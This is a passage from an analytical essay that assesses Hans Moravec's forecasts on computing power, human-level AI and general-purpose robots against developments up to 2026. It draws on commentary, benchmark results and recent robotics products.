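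Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, wasn't persuaded and asked whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 however much hardware it had. Another commenter, Mark Xu, replied that more computing improves every method within some range, beyond which the returns fall off steeply. In his model, new methods matter largely because they extend that range. Kosoy found this interesting but saw no reason for one smooth relation between computing and performance to hold across very different methods.

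Chess is a rare case in which the contributions of hardware and software can be measured separately. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computing by a factor of much more than 1,000. Hardware therefore looks several times more important. But for playing at the level of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs barely improve however much computing they get. The relative importance of hardware and software thus depends on which year's performance is the target, so the chess record supports Shulman on how much hardware contributed and Kosoy on whether hardware would have been enough.

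Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a result that took 5,300 lifetimes of computing in 2025 would take one lifetime about eight years later. The researchers measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for other abilities may fall at a different rate.

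The cost of using models has fallen even faster. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch had earlier found that the price-performance of graphics cards improved by only about a third a year, so most of the decline must come from smaller models, better software, more efficient use of chips and lower profit margins.

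These figures support Yudkowsky's view that the hardware requirement keeps changing. A model that needed a supercomputer's worth of computing can be matched a year later with a small fraction of it, and the estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't mark any special point in that decline. The figures don't show how the software improved. As Moravec argued in 1976, researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need computers. Some apparent progress in software is therefore a delayed effect of hardware, and nobody has a good measure of how much.

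Jacob Cannell, another commenter, agreed with Shulman that Yudkowsky had caricatured Moravec. He also thought computers were at or near parity with the brain, so most of the remaining uncertainty was about algorithms. His 2022 essay *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* compares animal brains and artificial networks by the total computing used to train them. It argues that this measure accounts for their relative abilities, and extrapolates from it to a 75 percent chance of human-level AI by 2032. The measure tests Moravec's idea better than running speed does, because it includes training, which takes most of the computing. But deciding which animal to compare with a chess program or a language model is a matter of judgment, with no agreed scale. Yudkowsky's objection to comparing brains and computers by the resources they consume also applies here.

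### The verdicts of 2026

Gwern once thought the link between computing power and intelligence was like numerology, but in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) he called the forecast of about 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 "remarkably accurate". He wrote the questions when he learned that a journalist had secured an interview with Moravec, and he asked why Moravec had been silent for almost twenty years "despite your vindication".

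That praise is for the hardware forecast. Gwern, who understood Moravec to have predicted human-level AI for roughly 2040, leaves open in his list whether the field is ahead, behind or on time. He also asks what the forecasts underweighted most, and the candidates include memory bandwidth, training data and willingness to spend.

Gwern showed the questions to GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, and got back objections and a more sceptical set. One of the new questions is which part of the compute forecast was "genuinely right" and which was "accidentally right". Another is whether Moravec underestimated how far text, images and video from the internet could replace physical experience. The new set also covers the gap between the compute needed to run a model and the compute needed to train it.

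Moravec, by then 77 and seriously ill, gave the interview in April. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, identified the interviewer as a journalist from New York magazine and reported Moravec's view that technology was advancing even faster than expected. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) reported a more restrained view, that AI was broadly on track and would not take much longer. Either way, he stood by the forecast, and he attributed some of his foresight to luck.

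Moravec was more candid about the method. He had expected advanced AI to be built from specially designed modules, with people coding particular abilities and deciding what the system would and wouldn't do. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks down the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec didn't take them seriously. According to Huxiu, he thought they copied the brain's outward form without an understanding of how it worked, and he was astonished when they led to a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

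Moravec partly anticipated the role of learning in his 1998 text. He wrote that most of the content of large robot programs was already "learned from example", and he described speech and text programs that developers had trained over months or years. But he expected learning to fill in a structure that engineers had designed, and didn't foresee that one general network, trained to predict text, would acquire abilities that nobody had planned.

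Moravec was right at least partly for good reasons. In 1976 he argued for trying crude methods on powerful computers, and he didn't need to know in advance which one would succeed. Neural networks turned out to be a crude method that worked once computers were powerful enough. He did less well on timing, because he never had a way to estimate how many years of experiments would be necessary.

### Which kinds of human-level AI exist in late 2026

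Whether Moravec was right also depends on what counts as human-level. Conversation is the easiest case. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a persona. The judges picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time.

AI is now well past ordinary human ability in some intellectual work. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and AI has since solved open research problems. If human-level AI means expert performance in demanding abstract subjects, it is reasonable to say that it has arrived in mathematics.

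OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. AI does not yet meet this definition because people still direct and check much of what it does, and a large share of paid work is physical.

Moravec's own definition was broader still, because it included perception, movement and skill with the hands. Machines remain well behind people in these areas, so AI in 2026 doesn't meet his definition. But he didn't expect machines to meet it until about 2038, according to his first book, or about 2048, according to his second.

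## Whether robots kept to his timetable

Moravec expected human physical skill to be the last ability that machines would match, but he also described what robots should manage along the way. His 1999 book *Robot* sets out four generations of "universal robots", machines that run different programs for different physical jobs, as computers do for different kinds of information. In *Hans Moravec*, an October 1997 interview with NOVA, he expected the first generation around 2010, the second around 2020 and the others about a decade apart. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gives the computing power each generation would need.

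| Generation | Computing power | Promised skills | Computing available to robots | Skills on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2010, lizard | 5,000 MIPS | Almost any simple chore, by a fixed program | Yes, by 2008 | No |
| Second, 2020, mouse | 100,000 MIPS | The same chores, improving with practice | Yes, by 2014 | No |
| Third, 2030, monkey | 5 million MIPS | Rehearsing tasks in simulation, imitating people, reading their moods | Yes, by 2019 | Not yet due |
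| Fourth, 2040, human | 100 million MIPS | Abstract reasoning about the physical world | Yes, by 2019, at 8-bit precision | Not yet due |

Moravec explained the differences between his four robot generations with household examples. A first-generation robot that catches its elbow on a cabinet door will catch it every time. A second-generation robot scores each way of doing a step, raising the score after a success and lowering it after a collision, so it gradually switches to the other arm. The third generation practises in a simulated room first, using rough knowledge, such as the fact that an egg needs a gentler grip than a knife. The fourth can work out general rules, such as that any open container of liquid spills when turned upside down.

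Moravec changed his dates more than once. In 1991, he thought reptile-like robots were possible within a decade. In the slides for his October 2000 talk, *Robots*, he predicted universal robots in 2020, but in an article two months later he wrote "perhaps by 2010". In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) chose 2020 again and expected the later generations within about 30, 40 and 50 years, which delays human-level robots to about 2053. Yet in his 2008 update of *Rise of the Robots*, he still expected the first generation by 2010. He gave 2010 most often, so it is a fair date to score, and 2020 is a lenient alternative.

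The 2003 article also contains an argument that doesn't depend on chip prices. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals as capable as guppies perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had made the same progress in about 20 years, so matching the remaining 350 million years of evolution should take about 35 more, until 2038. This assumes that evolutionary time measures engineering difficulty, and that problems will come up in the same order in engineering as they did in evolution.

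Moravec's animal comparisons are loose, so chores are a better test of his timetable. He put a guppy's brain at 0.01 grams in 2003 and 0.1 grams in 2008, and raised his estimate of its equivalent computing power from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS. His estimate for a lizard rose from 5,000 to 20,000 MIPS over roughly the same period.

### Carts, vacuum cleaners and cars

Robots had enough computing power on time. In 2008, by Moravec's figures, a $1,099 laptop ran at about 10,000 MIPS, twice what he had wanted for the first generation. Nvidia's Jetson TK1, a $192 computer board from 2014, was rated at 326 billion FLOP/s, about three times the second generation's requirement. Tesla's 2019 car computer was rated at 144 trillion 8-bit operations per second, more than even the fourth generation needed. Nvidia rates its Jetson Thor, a robot computer from 2025, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on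 4-bit numbers, or twenty times the fourth generation's requirement.

But the robots that sold well each did one job. Moravec and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid in February 2003 to make warehouse vehicles that find their way by sight. Moravec had learned from earlier failures that customers wanted to install a robot themselves and expected it to run for six months between mistakes. They returned machines that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. In 2004, he wrote that Seegrid's vehicles carried computers doing about a billion operations per second, "about the brainpower of a guppy by my numbers."

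Moravec had expected the first product within about a year of October 2003, but Seegrid had sold only its first dozen robots by late 2007. By then they ran at about 5,000 MIPS, his original figure for a lizard. A worker led the robot along a route once while it built a three-dimensional map using four pairs of cameras. It could then tow loads along that route, comparing a few thousand visual patches with the map about once a second. This was a real advance on vehicles that follow buried wires, but still a long way from a machine that could do almost any simple chore.

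Moravec thought the market would grow once robots no longer needed specially prepared buildings. Warehouse robots later became common, but many still need such buildings. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, and many of its machines steer by coded markers on floors that people stay off.

Moravec expected robot vacuum cleaners to be the first mass-market robots, and in 1997 he expected one within five to ten years. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) illustrates a small machine with a 1,000-MIPS computer that memorizes a home in three dimensions, cleans under the furniture, recharges itself and empties its own dust. The Roomba, which iRobot launched in 2002, cost about $200 and moved at random. Neato's XV-11 mapped rooms with a laser in 2010, and in 2018 iRobot sold a Roomba that both mapped the home and emptied itself. That combination was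 therefore about a decade late. According to Huxiu, Moravec said in 2026 that his latest vacuum cleaner, a Roborock, was the first to meet the expectations he had in the 1980s.

He thought the next step would be a cleaning robot with an arm for picking things up. Roborock sells one, the Saros Z70, but in TechRadar's tests it failed to identify and move objects by itself, and the user had to control the pincer remotely.

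Self-driving cars come closest to the mobility he predicted. In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V drove itself for more than 95 percent of a trip across the United States, using a 25-MIPS laptop. Several driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005, and others drove in simulated city traffic for half a day in 2007. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Automating the last few percent of driving took 25 years and far more computing than Moravec had allowed for perception and navigation. Tesla's 2019 computer was rated faster than his estimate for a whole human brain, but drivers still had to supervise the car.

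### Moravec's paradox and language models

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning. *Mind Children* noted that computers did well at mathematics, chess and intelligence tests but lacked "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility", as quoted in the 2023 Atlantic article *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*.

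Moravec's explanation was that animals that were bad at finding food or escaping predators died, so hundreds of millions of years of selection improved those abilities, while arithmetic made no difference to survival. He imagined rewiring a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits that each do 100 calculations a second. It would do 10^12 a second, a million times as many as a 1-MIPS computer. People manage about one digit a second, so early computers looked powerful only because researchers were comparing them with people at arithmetic, which people do very badly.

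Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an analysis for Epoch AI, finds at best a weak correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Machines now recognize objects in pictures well, so perception is partly solved, and the larger remaining difficulty is physically handling objects.

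*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* calls the evidence for the paradox "flaky". A test would rate a sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for AI and plot the results, but the answer depends on which tasks are sampled. This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. The sampling problem matters less for Moravec's timetable, which names particular chores, so anyone can check whether robots can do them.

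Language models fit Moravec's paradox, since they can write programs and prove theorems while no machine can yet clean an ordinary bathroom. Moravec would have expected this order, because he compared the progress of AI to a flood rising over human skills, which would reach theorem proving before hand-eye coordination.

But he didn't expect broad reasoning to arrive before animal skills. His timetable put it last because it needed the third generation's simulator. He thought the symbols in a reasoning program meant nothing until something connected them to the world. A medical program needed a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. Language models learned much of what such programs lacked from text and pictures. They can explain why an egg needs a gentle grip without ever having controlled a hand, and they can discuss an owner's feelings, which he expected only of a robot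 with the mind of a monkey. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether this is exactly his paradox or a violation of what he expected. It is the paradox as he stated it in 1988, and it also violates the order of development he proposed in the 1990s.

### General-purpose robots in 2025 and 2026

Robots can now do backflips, but in December 2025 Fortune (2025) reported from an AI conference that many still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. A month later, executives told Fortune that robots were close to being able to use door handles. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, describes a proposed "Robot Olympics" whose events include scrubbing grease off a pan, using a door key and reversing a pair of socks. Robotics experts consider these tasks exceptionally hard for a robot to do autonomously.

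Controlled tests give similar results. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on 50 household tasks in simulation and supplied 10,000 recordings of people doing them by remote control. The winning team, Ilia Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26 percent, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Those tasks were in the training data, so the score probably overstates how well the system would do on new ones. Physical Intelligence reported the same year that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That is close to what Moravec wanted from the first generation, but the report comes from the developer and covers a narrow set of chores.

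Remote control makes demonstrations hard to judge. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from the company 1X. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do, and the robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. In February 2026, Fortune reported in a headline that a $20,000 humanoid for household chores "still needs help". That August, the head of a company famous for backflipping robots said the field was still years from its "ChatGPT moment".

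Sales of humanoid robots are small too. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in factories worldwide at more than four million, but most of these repeat a set task in a fixed place.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, publishes a yearly scorecard of his own technology predictions. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) quotes him as saying that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine". Brooks dates such a robot to 2048, whereas Moravec expected monkey-like robots by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks also dismissed Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks has spent decades selling simpler robots, so he isn't a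 neutral judge, but test results so far are much closer to his expectations than to Moravec's.

### Why robots fell behind

In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that if his assumption about computing power was wrong, people would someday find skills that robots couldn't acquire even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. Household work now looks like such a skill, at least if computing power is measured by rated speed. There are several possible reasons for this, some more damaging to his forecast than others.

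Of the possible explanations for the delay, a shortage of onboard computing would damage Moravec's forecast least, because robots would then need only better chips. A chip's rated speed does overstate what a robot can use. OpenVLA, a robot-control model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters and produces about six commands a second on an RTX 4090 graphics card, which is slow for catching a slipping glass. The limit is mostly how fast the card reads memory. Each command requires reading 14 gigabytes of parameters seven times, and the card reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it can't produce much more than ten commands a second. But robots in a warehouse or laboratory can use a larger computer by radio, as Moravec's Stanford Cart did, and this hasn't produced a machine that can do general housework.

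The lack of movement data is a more serious problem for Moravec's forecast. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recorded demonstrations, and people usually have to make such recordings by guiding a real robot, whereas developers of language models could collect text that people had already written. Cheaper chips don't speed up human demonstrators, so a forecast based on the price of computing doesn't account for the time they need. Simulation partly avoids this problem by using computing power to let robots practice virtually. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot in simulation to run and to get up after a fall, an early success for the kind of simulated rehearsal Moravec had forecast for 2030. Simulating grip, cloth and liquids accurately is much harder. Moravec thought a strict physical simulation would remain out of reach and wanted thousands of programmers to supply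 rules of thumb instead.

The state of robot hands also counts against Moravec, who wrote in 2000 that engineers could already build bodies adequate for manual work and that only the minds were missing. Brooks argues that human dexterity depends heavily on touch, which most robot hands barely sense and which video can't record. Remote operation is a rough test of whether a robot's body or its software is at fault. If a person can do a chore through the robot, its body is good enough for that chore. NEO's body passed this test, since its operator did load the dishwasher. But loading three items took five minutes, which suggests that better software alone wouldn't make NEO a useful servant.

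Cost explains robots' slow sales better than it explains their missing skills. Moravec knew that robots had to compete with cheap labour, and in 2003 he compared a driver's wage of perhaps $10 an hour with at least $500 an hour for a supercomputer. Computing then became much cheaper, but the prices of motors, gearboxes, hands and repairs didn't fall as fast. High prices also slow research, because fewer robots in use means less data to train the next ones. His forecast had instead relied on sales of simple robots to pay for developing better ones.
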